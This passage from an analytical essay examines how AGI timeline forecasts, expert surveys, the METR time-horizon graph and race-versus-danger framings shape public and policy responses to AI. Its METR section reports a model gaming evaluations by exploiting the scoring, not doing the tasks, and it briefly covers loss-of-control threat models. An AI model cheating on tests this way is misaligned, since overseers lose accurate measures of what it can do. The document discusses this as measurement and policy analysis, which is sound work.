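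A journalist could truthfully write that this forecaster's most likely year for AGI is 2028, that she gives it even odds of arriving by 2032, or that she thinks it will probably not have arrived by the end of 2030. A reader who sees only the first version may think she expects AGI in 2028, the same mistake that the title of *AI 2027* encouraged. The most likely period also depends on how the years are grouped. The largest figure in the table is for 2033–2040, but only because that row covers eight years.

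A conditional forecast assumes that something else is true. If the forecaster gives her median assuming that AGI arrives at some point, she leaves out the 10 per cent for "never" and divides her other probabilities by 0.9. Her running total for 2031 rises from 46 to 51 per cent, so her median moves a year earlier, to 2031, without any change in her beliefs.

With real forecasts, the condition can matter much more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2100, by the judgment of most of the panel, and a median date of 2050 if it did. Multiplying the two gives

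0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

so the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 per cent, and the date with even odds falls later. This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Still, a headline saying "experts expect AGI by 2050" would turn a probability below one half into an expectation.

### Every task and every occupation

The clearest example of a question's wording determining the forecast date comes from AI Impacts, which since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines two milestones. High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is possible when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not employers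 adopt the machines.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Taken literally, the definitions don't allow full automation to become possible after high-level machine intelligence. But in the researchers' combined forecasts, full automation reaches a 50 per cent chance decades later than high-level machine intelligence does.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
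|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2022 and 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), although AI Impacts' first report on the 2022 survey gave 2059 for every task. The figures for the current edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. Even the current figures record what researchers thought almost two years ago.

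AI Impacts put the two questions to different, randomly chosen respondents, so, as with the forecasters in Istanbul, no individual had to contradict himself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether the researchers really expected the world to have machines that do everything better than people and then make little use of them for generations. The researchers probably weren't imagining such a future.

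AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, but has suggested several explanations. People asked about full automation had to think about particular occupations first, and picturing a surgeon or a plumber may make automation seem further off. Some may have counted physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. Others may have answered as if full automation required employers to adopt the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes this last mistake when it describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

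Asking about the same milestone in a different way can also produce different dates. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the years in which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and asked others for the chance after 10, 20 and 50 years. Respondents who were asked for years generally implied earlier arrival. Researchers then have to choose how to turn each person's three answers into a full curve and how to combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, and got a median of 2073.

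Someone reporting the 2023 survey could therefore give 2047, 2073 or 2116 as the date with even odds, or cite the 10 per cent chance of machines that do every task by 2027. Most coverage used the earlier dates. VentureBeat, for example, led with a 50 per cent chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in about 20 years, and stressed that the chance could reach 10 per cent in three. AI Impacts had encouraged this by making high-level machine intelligence its main result. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) acknowledged that omitting the full-automation answers, which had been strikingly later in 2016, was biased. It also warned that the date assumed no major disruption to science, a condition rarely included in headlines.

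The trend still means something, because the questions have stayed almost the same and both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2024, which wording alone can't explain. But the date for every occupation fell by 48 years between two surveys a year apart, so it is a poor basis for planning around any particular decade.

### Criticism of the surveys, and the reply

Journalists have paid even more attention to the researchers' answers about extinction. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That wording leaves out disempowerment, which people could survive, and suggests that researchers agreed on 5 per cent, when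 it was the median of their answers.

For the 2024 survey, Portfolio reports a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent for the same question. The median's apparent doubling in a year may reflect only a few changed answers. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5 per cent for years and then jump to 10 when a few respondents change their minds. In 2023, one of the three versions of the question already had a median of 10 per cent. Both the median and the mean are legitimate summaries, but a writer who wants to alarm people will prefer the mean, which is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

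Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and refused to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them were asked from the perspective of people who fear AI, and that some made respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. His objection is fair if the aim is to assess a particular danger, but it is weak evidence that the figure is too high. The experiments on unpacking suggest that listing the ways AI could kill everyone would have raised people's answers.

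Other critics questioned who had answered the survey. Only 15 per cent of the people invited responded in 2023, and 10 per cent in the latest edition. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that AI Impacts hadn't invited people from the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that busy senior researchers ignore such emails, as she had. Some critics also distrusted the survey's funding, part of which came from organisations that campaign about existential risk.

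Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered most of these points in *FAQ*. She wrote that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people worried about extinction had little reason to respond more often than others. About 95 per cent of those who began the survey finished it, which means that few sceptics could have quit because the questions offended them. Half the respondents saw questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before any mention of extinction. Grace also wrote that such work is easy to fund, and that AI Impacts spent much of the money it raised on paying respondents to reduce bias.

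Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 per cent, so committed worriers can't have produced the headline figure. But the match raises a different problem, because these respondents had hardly considered the question. Five per cent may be what a person writes down when an outcome seems unlikely but too serious to dismiss. Grace considers the possibility that respondents with little practice in probabilities say 5 per cent when they mean something far smaller. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are highly reliable, and thinks people should treat them as rough estimates and a reason to investigate.

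She also argues that the surveys refute the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction, even if every number in them is rough. But they can't support far more precise conclusions, such as that the danger doubled between 2023 and 2024.

### The METR graph

Charts look more objective than opinions, and few charts about AI have been as influential as METR's time-horizon graph. METR, the group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first published it in March 2025. It shows, for each model, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR works this out in four steps:

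1. It assembles a set of tasks, mostly in software, whose results it can score.
2. It has skilled people do the tasks and records their times, or estimates how long the tasks would take them.
3. It has each AI model attempt the tasks and records how often it succeeds.
4. It fits a curve to these results and finds the task length at which the model's chance of success is 50 per cent.

The curve has the form

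P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time, *H* is the model's time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the formula gives one half. Take an invented model with a horizon of 12 hours and *b* equal to two thirds.

| Time the task takes a skilled human | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 44 seconds | 99% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
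| 12 hours | 50% |
| 96 hours | 20% |

These values are close to those of leading models in the spring of 2026. METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, while the Forecasting Research Institute put the longest 80 per cent horizon in April at 1.5 hours. Someone who wants to impress an audience can quote the 50 per cent figure, which is about eight times as large, and the audience will rarely ask about the success rate.

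The top row of the table is more a warning about the formula than a result. METR (2026) explained that measuring a real 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2 per cent of the tasks were faulty, no model could reach 99 per cent, and METR would have to record a horizon of zero for every model.

Sydney Von Arx of METR told *MIT Technology Review* that people read too much into the graph, according to the journalist Derek Thompson's essay on its misreadings. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human 12 hours, which the model may finish or fail within minutes. The simplest mistake is to think it means the model can work alone for 12 hours.

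Another mistake is to treat success half the time as competence. In a passage published with *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, in the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, one writer compares two users of a model that succeeds at 16-hour tasks half the time. A researcher who checks every result can keep only the good ones, which may save a great deal of work. A company that sends the output straight to customers needs a success rate between 95 and 99.9 per cent, so the model is useless to it. The graph is correct, but its 50 per cent success rate is a suitable standard only for the researcher.

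Viewers may also forget that the tasks mostly involve software. Each task is also self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require them to work with others. METR gave this as one reason speculating about horizons of months or years is fraught. Viewers can easily extend the line on the graph to a three-year horizon, but it isn't clear what a three-year task would be or which jobs a model could take over if it could do one.

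Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is harsher. It calls the tasks contrived, says the sample of human workers is far too small and drawn from METR's own peers, and concludes that flawed research can win over even experts if it lends "a sheen of rigor" to a story they already accept. The criticism of the human sample matters less for the trend than for the level. If the people METR timed were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be. Correcting the error would move the whole line down by one doubling on the graph's logarithmic scale without changing its slope, so models would reach any given horizon one doubling period later than the graph implies. The slope would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. Unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem, because models might improve faster at tidy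 exercises than at ordinary work.

The graph is appealing because everyone knows what an hour is and a straight line seems to show where the trend will go next. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, has called it the most important graph in AI. He grants that most valuable work isn't made up of well-defined, hour-long tasks and that models are bad at the rest of it, but he uses the graph to argue that this is about to change. The graph can't establish that, because it measures progress on well-defined tasks.

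But people who know the graph well don't always extend it. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters when a model would have an 80 per cent horizon of at least eight hours. Getting there from 1.5 hours takes about 2.4 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the rate METR had measured from 2019 to 2025, a model would reach eight hours around September 2027, or sooner at the faster rate since 2024. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. So the experts used METR's measure but still expected the trend to slow, or at least gave a lot of weight to the possibility.

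A model's horizon can also vary widely depending on how METR counts cheating, in which the model gets a task marked as done by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11 hours if cheating attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes.

The gap is so wide partly because the curve is shallow and METR has few very long tasks. In the invented example, if a change in scoring doubled the model's odds of success at every task length, its success rate on 12-hour tasks would rise from 50 to 67 per cent, and its horizon would rise from 12 hours to about 34. METR warned that the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Treating cheating as failure makes sense for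 measuring how much useful work the model can do. Someone worried about dangerous abilities might reasonably want to know about the cheating as well, since finding a way around a test also takes skill. But a chart has room for only one point per model, and most viewers will never learn that METR could have placed it 25 times higher.

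## How framing AI as a race, a danger or an ordinary technology changes the response

Two people can read the same forecast correctly and still want opposite policies because they frame it differently. Suppose two officials agree that powerful AI will probably arrive within five years. One thinks first about a rival country getting it sooner, so she wants to speed up development, while the other thinks first about people losing control of it, so he wants to slow development down.

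### Same forecast, opposite policies

The officials might even agree about what each policy would do. Say that both expect speeding up to cut the chance of the rival getting there first from 40 to 20 per cent, and to raise the chance of losing control from 5 to 10 per cent (the numbers are invented). If *R* is the loss from a rival's victory and *D* is the loss from losing control, speeding up is the better choice when

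0.20 × *R* > 0.05 × *D*,

or when *D* is less than four times *R*. An official who thinks losing control would be twice as bad as a rival's victory should speed up, and one who thinks it would be ten times as bad should slow down. Neither has the facts wrong. But someone who has only ever heard AI discussed as a race may leave *D* out altogether, and then speeding up always wins. Someone who has only heard about the danger may do the same with *R*.

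People who share a frame can still favor different policies if they disagree about the forecast. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden and Trump administrations both saw AI as a race with China. Key Biden officials worried that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage, so they restricted China's access to advanced chips. Several of Trump's advisers didn't think AGI was close. One of them, David Sacks, described winning as having the world run on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad.

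Framing AI as a race doesn't have to mean speeding up. The essays in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) start from a contest between the United States and China but propose new forms of joint governance, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

### Five frames and their best cases

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is the best-known statement of the race frame. He argues that advanced AI will be militarily decisive, that the Chinese Communist Party will come to realise this, and that the United States should spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy to stay ahead. His case is strongest if other countries would not match American restraint, because another country would then build the technology if the United States slowed down. He also argues that a country with a comfortable lead can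 give up some of it to make AI safe, while a country only weeks ahead cannot.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares heads, treats loss of control over AI as the main concern. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses MIRI's text *The Problem* to represent this frame. MIRI argues that companies are trying to build AI that pursues goals, because such AI is useful, and that a system much more capable than people would have little reason to keep them alive. It wants governments to create an "off switch", the ability to halt AI development worldwide. The best argument for this frame is that extinction can't be undone, whereas a government that pauses AI needlessly can start again later, with some loss.

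The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sees slowing down as the main danger. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he claims that more technology can solve any material problem, and he blames delay for deaths that faster AI would have prevented. The first claim is exaggerated, but the second is a serious argument. If AI brings a cure forward by five years, the people it saves in those years matter as much as the victims of an AI accident would.

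The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, focuses on harms that AI is already causing. In its 2022 research philosophy, DAIR calls for affected communities to help decide what researchers build, and for a right to refuse harmful systems. Of the five frames, this focus on present harms has the best evidence. Robert Williams, whose wrongful arrest featured in the emails to state legislators, can describe what happened to him. A legislature can respond to such harms without first deciding when AGI will arrive.

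Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, named the fifth frame in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect its effects to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work before a new capability makes much difference. Economic history gives some support for this, since factories were slow to benefit from electric motors (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, *Method, Mind, and Morality*, 2026). Steam engines had driven all the machines through one large shaft, and managers took time to realise that separate motors let them rearrange the whole floor. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that make society more resilient over policies that restrict who can have AI.

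Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, makes the related argument that AI is a tool under human direction. He objects to talk of AI "deciding" things because it diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build or buy the system. He also makes the much more controversial claim that today's systems have no intentions. His point about responsibility doesn't depend on that claim, since a factory owner is responsible for an explosion even if nobody intended it.

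Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Aschenbrenner and MIRI partly about the forecast itself. If AI research becomes fully automated within a few years and progress then accelerates sharply, the response Narayanan and Kapoor recommend will be too slow, however one frames AI. If change takes decades, an emergency programme to win the race or halt it would be a serious mistake.

### Whether China is racing

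The race frame also includes the factual claim that the other side is racing too, which Transformer's article challenges. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view than to Aschenbrenner's. The government also hasn't brought the country's computing power under central control, as a large state-led AGI project would require.

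This is good evidence that Beijing isn't running an all-out AGI programme in public, but weaker evidence about what it wants. Governments don't publish every military project. China also has fewer advanced chips, partly because the United States restricts their sale, so it has good reason to focus on applications even if it wants to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, though Chinese companies invest far less than American ones.

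American companies find the race frame useful. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described the rule in Washington as "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind China. In 2024 a campaign website paid for by Andreessen's firm warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of proposals ranging from datacentres to looser copyright rules.

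But a claim that is convenient for lobbyists can still be true. The lobbying helps explain why the race frame is so common and is a reason to check it, but it is weak evidence about what China is doing. Transformer also has interests here, which it discloses. Its main funder also supported two research organisations that the article credits with shaping Biden's chip policy. The article draws on a paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has warned about race rhetoric since 2018.

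### What one article does to opinion

Researchers at Georgia State University tested how much a single article can change Americans' views of AI. In May 2024, they randomly assigned people to read about 400 words on the benefits of AI, a matching article on its risks, or only a short definition. Both articles covered topics such as health care, work and education. The table shows the average difference from the group that read only the definition, on seven-point scales.

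| Question | After the article on benefits | After the article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is it for the federal government to regulate AI? | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand future problems before releasing more AI? | No significant change | +0.31 |

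The article on risks had at least twice the effect of the article on benefits. It lowered support for AI by more than half a point but raised support for regulation by much less, perhaps because people can dislike a technology without trusting the government to control it.

These effects are probably larger than such articles would have in everyday life. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but had no comparable check for the definition-only group, so the remaining readers may have been more patient or interested than the people they were compared with. Readers also answered straight after reading, without seeing the opposing article.

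Shorter messages have much less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment from 2021, 58 per cent of people who saw no message about AI supported its development. One sentence about social progress raised this to 59 per cent, and one about AI possibly ending humanity lowered it to 55. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

The longer articles also changed the information readers received, not just the emphasis. Learning that AI might diagnose diseases more accurately gives a reader a reason to support it, whatever the frame. To isolate framing, researchers would have to give everyone the same forecast and vary only what comes first. The Georgia State experiment also compared good news with bad news, so it can't show whether people respond differently when AI is framed as a race with China than when it is framed as a loss of control.

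### Which frames reach politicians

Politicians' attention may depend on the frame even if the average voter's opinion changes little. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million public Twitter messages on AI with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and early 2021. He sorted them into economic, geopolitical and ethical frames and tested whether the public's use of a frame predicted its later use in Congress. In its simplest form, the test is

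*C*(now) = *a* + *b* × *C*(before) + *c* × *P*(before) + error,

where *C* is how much Congress uses the frame and *P* is how much the public does. If *c* is above zero, the public's earlier messages help predict what Congress does next, even after allowing for Congress's own habits.

Schiff found that the public led Congress's attention to AI in general, but among the frames it did so only for the economy. Public discussion of ethics didn't lead members of Congress to discuss ethics more, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get present harms onto the agenda through public debate. The result for the economy doesn't prove that the public influenced Congress, because Twitter users and members of Congress may both react to the same news about jobs, with the users reacting sooner. Schiff also measured what politicians wrote, not how they voted. In the later email experiment with state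 legislators, ethics attracted as much engagement as competition did.

Frames may matter more once legislators have to vote. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied why some AI bills divided the parties and others didn't. In a survey in late 2021 and early 2022, 76 per cent of Democratic state legislators and 70 per cent of Republicans thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. But only 129 of 7,355 offices replied, so the margin of error on that six-point gap is about 16 points, and those who answered were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

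One of their case studies is a 2019 Idaho bill on algorithms that assess whether defendants should be released before trial. Supporters first argued that the algorithms could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, the Republican sponsor shifted to transparency, saying that nobody could tell how much weight an algorithm gave to each factor. The bill then passed unanimously. The American Bail Coalition was one of its strongest supporters, and an opponent of the bill said that risk assessments would help replace the existing bail system.

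The same contrast appeared in Colorado. A 2021 bill on insurance pricing focused on discrimination and passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican support, and discrimination was one of several concerns in the debate.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that lawmakers cooperate more easily when AI seems to create a new problem than when it revives an old party dispute. Their cases fit this conclusion but can't establish it, because other things changed along with the frame. Idaho's legislators also dropped the requirement that the algorithms be free from bias, which left a weaker bill that was easier to support. In Colorado, ten insurance associations opposed the first bill and no academics testified, while six academics supported the second. The researchers also studied only bills that became law.

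If they are right, loss of control may remain a bipartisan concern for longer than racial bias, because neither party has a long-standing position on loss of control. Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on AI in general has already begun to break down as lobbying grows and proposals get tougher. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) still doesn't find AI to be a polarised issue among the public, although supporters of the two parties differ somewhat.

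### Whether warnings backfire

Some people worry that warning about superintelligence makes others want to build it. Anthis and colleagues describe how this could happen. An advocate says that superintelligence is coming, so governments must regulate AI strictly. As the message spreads, people shorten it to "superintelligence is coming", and investors and entrepreneurs take that as a reason to enter the field early.

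Anthis and colleagues interviewed 57 AI professionals and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, but they didn't measure this effect and they present it only as a plausible mechanism. Their one example is a 2023 post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had been crucial to the decision to start OpenAI and had helped its rival DeepMind get funding.

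Altman was there, so his account is some evidence, but he also benefits from suggesting that his best-known critic helped to create the industry. Even if he is right about Yudkowsky's influence, AI might have developed almost as quickly without the warnings. The technology looked profitable, so other people might have founded similar companies a little later.

Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and according to Transformer it now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and datacentres. This suggests that forecasts of AGI can attract money, but it doesn't show a warning backfiring, which would require people to do the opposite of what its author wanted. Aschenbrenner had called for a huge build-out, so investors who paid for one were taking his advice.

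In the Georgia State experiment, reading about risks made people less supportive of AI. This is evidence against the backfire hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because a few founders and investors can matter more than millions of mildly worried citizens. A proper test would give investors or engineers the same warning with and without its call for regulation, then see where they put their money or apply for jobs.

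Warnings can also fail because people stop listening. One professional told Anthis and colleagues that he switches off completely when he hears words like "catastrophic".

Another worry is that talk of a race could start one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish race rhetoric from an actual race and warn that both could encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. A simple game shows how talk alone could start a race. Suppose two governments each value the outcomes as follows.

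| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow down | 4 | 1 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

If *q* is the probability that the other government slows down, slowing down is worth 1 + 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2 + *q*. Slowing down is better when *q* is above one half. A speech that lowers one government's estimate of *q* from 60 to 40 per cent would therefore lead that government to race, even though it still prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the other government did, and the speech would make no difference. So whether race rhetoric can be self-fulfilling depends on whether governments would rather slow down together, as critics of the race frame usually assume, or win, as its supporters usually assume.

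There is little direct evidence of how framing changes the response to AI. According to an article in Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said that the American action plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" had made it harder to argue for safety measures in China. This is what we would expect to hear if race framing weakened the case for safety, but it is one person's remark. Talk of a race also hasn't ruled out diplomacy, since the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI.

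People worried about AI catastrophe also helped shape the rivalry. The officials and advisers behind the 2022 chip controls included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. One could say this backfired, because the controls made relations with China more competitive. But someone who thinks the greatest danger is a close race between two countries could call it a success, because the controls slowed China.

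One small pilot suggests that imagining a confrontation could make cooperation seem more likely. A researcher asked 42 people from LessWrong's Telegram channel to estimate the chance of various agreements between the United States and China over the next 100 years. About half first imagined that they were the US president, that China's AI was beginning to improve itself rapidly, and that advisers were recommending a military strike.

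| Agreement between the US and China | Without the crisis | After imagining the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| To inspect each other's AI laboratories and datacentres | 23% | 28% |
| To pause AI development robustly | 13% | 19% |
| To move most AI research into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates rose, and a combined test gave a *p*-value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about one time in 25. With so few participants, this is weak support, especially as someone who is optimistic about one agreement will tend to be optimistic about all four. Predicting cooperation also isn't the same as supporting it, and the participants may simply have thought that a frightening crisis would force governments to negotiate. Of those who imagined the crisis, 38 per cent,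 or about eight people, authorised the strike.

### Whether extreme scenarios narrow the choices

Oldenburg and Papyshev make a different complaint, that dramatic visions of AI leave policymakers with too few options. They compared MIRI's text with Andreessen's manifesto and DAIR's research philosophy and found that each presents the future as more or less fixed unless society adopts one particular remedy. The remedy is a global halt for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen and a transfer of power to marginalised communities for DAIR. Policies that fit none of these visions, such as adjusting rules as evidence comes in, then get less attention.

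Oldenburg and Papyshev see signs of such thinking in policy. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which treats the amount of computation as a measure of danger and can miss harms that depend on how people use a system. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses into risk categories in advance, but a system classed as low-risk may cause serious harm in an unexpected setting. They would prefer regulators to monitor systems continuously and reclassify them as needed.

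Their evidence doesn't show that the visions caused these policies. They read one text from each camp and say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers. Regulators might have chosen a computing threshold just because computation is easy to measure. One of their own examples also counts against the charge, because Britain's AI Security Institute studies catastrophic risks and still works on ordinary harms such as misuse and bias.

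In Hoes and Gilardi's study, headlines about catastrophe didn't reduce people's concern about present harms, and Anthis and colleagues suggest that concern about one risk may increase concern about others. But a legislature has limited time, and a committee that spends its session on superintelligence can't spend it on facial recognition, even if its members worry about both.

Ignoring extreme scenarios also narrows policy. A government that assumes AI will remain an ordinary technology has little reason to work out how it would halt a dangerous training run, or to negotiate with other countries about when to halt one. Officials can adjust the rules on biased hiring software as evidence comes in, because they can observe the harm and correct it, but the first clear evidence of losing control of an AI system might come too late to act on. A government can prepare for that possibility while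 tightening the rules on hiring software.

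## Why some experts are believed and others are not

An official who wants to prepare for a loss of control over AI first has to decide whose warnings to trust. She can't test the latest models or check a forecaster's calculations, and neither can most legislators, investors and journalists, so they judge the source instead. They look at what a person has achieved, what he has seen as an insider, what he gave up to speak out, how often he has been right before and how many others agree. Each of these is useful to know, but supports a narrower conclusion than people tend to draw from it.

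### Achievement, inside knowledge and sacrifice

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the research behind modern AI. Both received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024. When Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, newspapers around the world reported it, although Eliezer Yudkowsky had been making similar arguments for some twenty years. After that, it was harder to argue that only people who don't understand AI are afraid of it.

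Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's achievements don't show that their fear of AI is justified. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, dismisses that fear. Forecasting AI's effects on society also requires predicting how companies, governments and workers will behave, and the award doesn't recognise that skill. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still hiring them. Hinton and Bengio's change of mind may be better evidence than their prizes. Both used to think that dangerous AI was a long way off, so a lifelong attachment to the idea can't explain their current fear.

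Former employees of AI companies have a different advantage. They may have used models months before release, and they know what their colleagues expect and how carefully the company tests its systems. This knowledge helps in judging the next year or so, but much less in judging 2035, because the company has no direct evidence about that year either. Outsiders often can't check what former employees report because the evidence is confidential. Those who leave and speak out are also probably more worried than the colleagues who stay, who often own shares in the company.

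When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, expecting to lose equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' equity, but he didn't know that when he decided. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, and it rules out the explanation that he warned about AI for the money, at least at that point. But it is little evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2027 or 2040, because people have made greater sacrifices for beliefs that turned out to be false.

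### Forecasting records

Superforecasters have the only credential here that directly concerns forecasting. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that ordinary people in earlier government-funded tournaments had forecast at least as accurately as experts in some fields. But those tournaments hadn't assessed how well people explained their forecasts, and Karger thought this was one reason policymakers hesitate to use the forecasts. An official will find it harder to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online than on analysts who can tell her which mechanisms matter.

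This preference is reasonable because an official who knows the reasoning can notice when one of its assumptions fails. But a causal explanation also makes an event seem more likely than it is, as the forecasters in Istanbul showed. The official may therefore trust the analyst who explains well over the forecaster who is usually right.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6 per cent, while superforecasters put it at 1 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the experts said 20 per cent and the superforecasters 9 per cent. Karger said that the superforecasters might know too little about the subject, that the experts might be biased, and that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. A good record on questions that take a year or two to settle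 shows that someone weighs evidence well, but nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction.

### Signatures and official reports

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and several hundred others. The sentence gives no probability, date or remedy, which helps explain how so many people could sign it. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent this century can agree with it, and so can someone who expects extinction within ten years. Like the members of Kent's board, the signatories approved the same text without necessarily meaning the same thing. The statement shows that the concern is respectable among leading researchers, but not how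 many share it, because it doesn't record who declined to sign.

A long list of signatures is stronger evidence if the signers reached their views independently. Suppose each person is 1.1 times as likely to sign if the danger is real as if it isn't. If 100 people signed after separate investigations, their signatures together would be more than 13,000 times as likely if the danger is real (1.1 to the hundredth power). If the same book persuaded all 100, their signatures add little to the evidence in the book. Real lists fall somewhere between these two cases, and a reader usually can't tell where.

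Employees' letters, such as the one of July 2026, combine many signers with inside knowledge, and the signers may be risking their careers. But colleagues see the same internal evidence and discuss it with each other, so their opinions are even less independent than those of professors at different universities. A letter with 500 names also means something different at a company with 1,000 employees than at one with 10,000. Employees who don't sign may disagree with the letter or may want to keep their jobs, so their silence is hard to interpret.

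Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, about 100 experts contribute to it, and some 30 governments, along with the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, nominated members of its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations. Where experts disagree, such as on how fast AI will advance, it describes the range of views instead of choosing one, so a government can cite it without appearing to take a side. A claim that the report presents as agreed has also survived objections from people with different views and interests.

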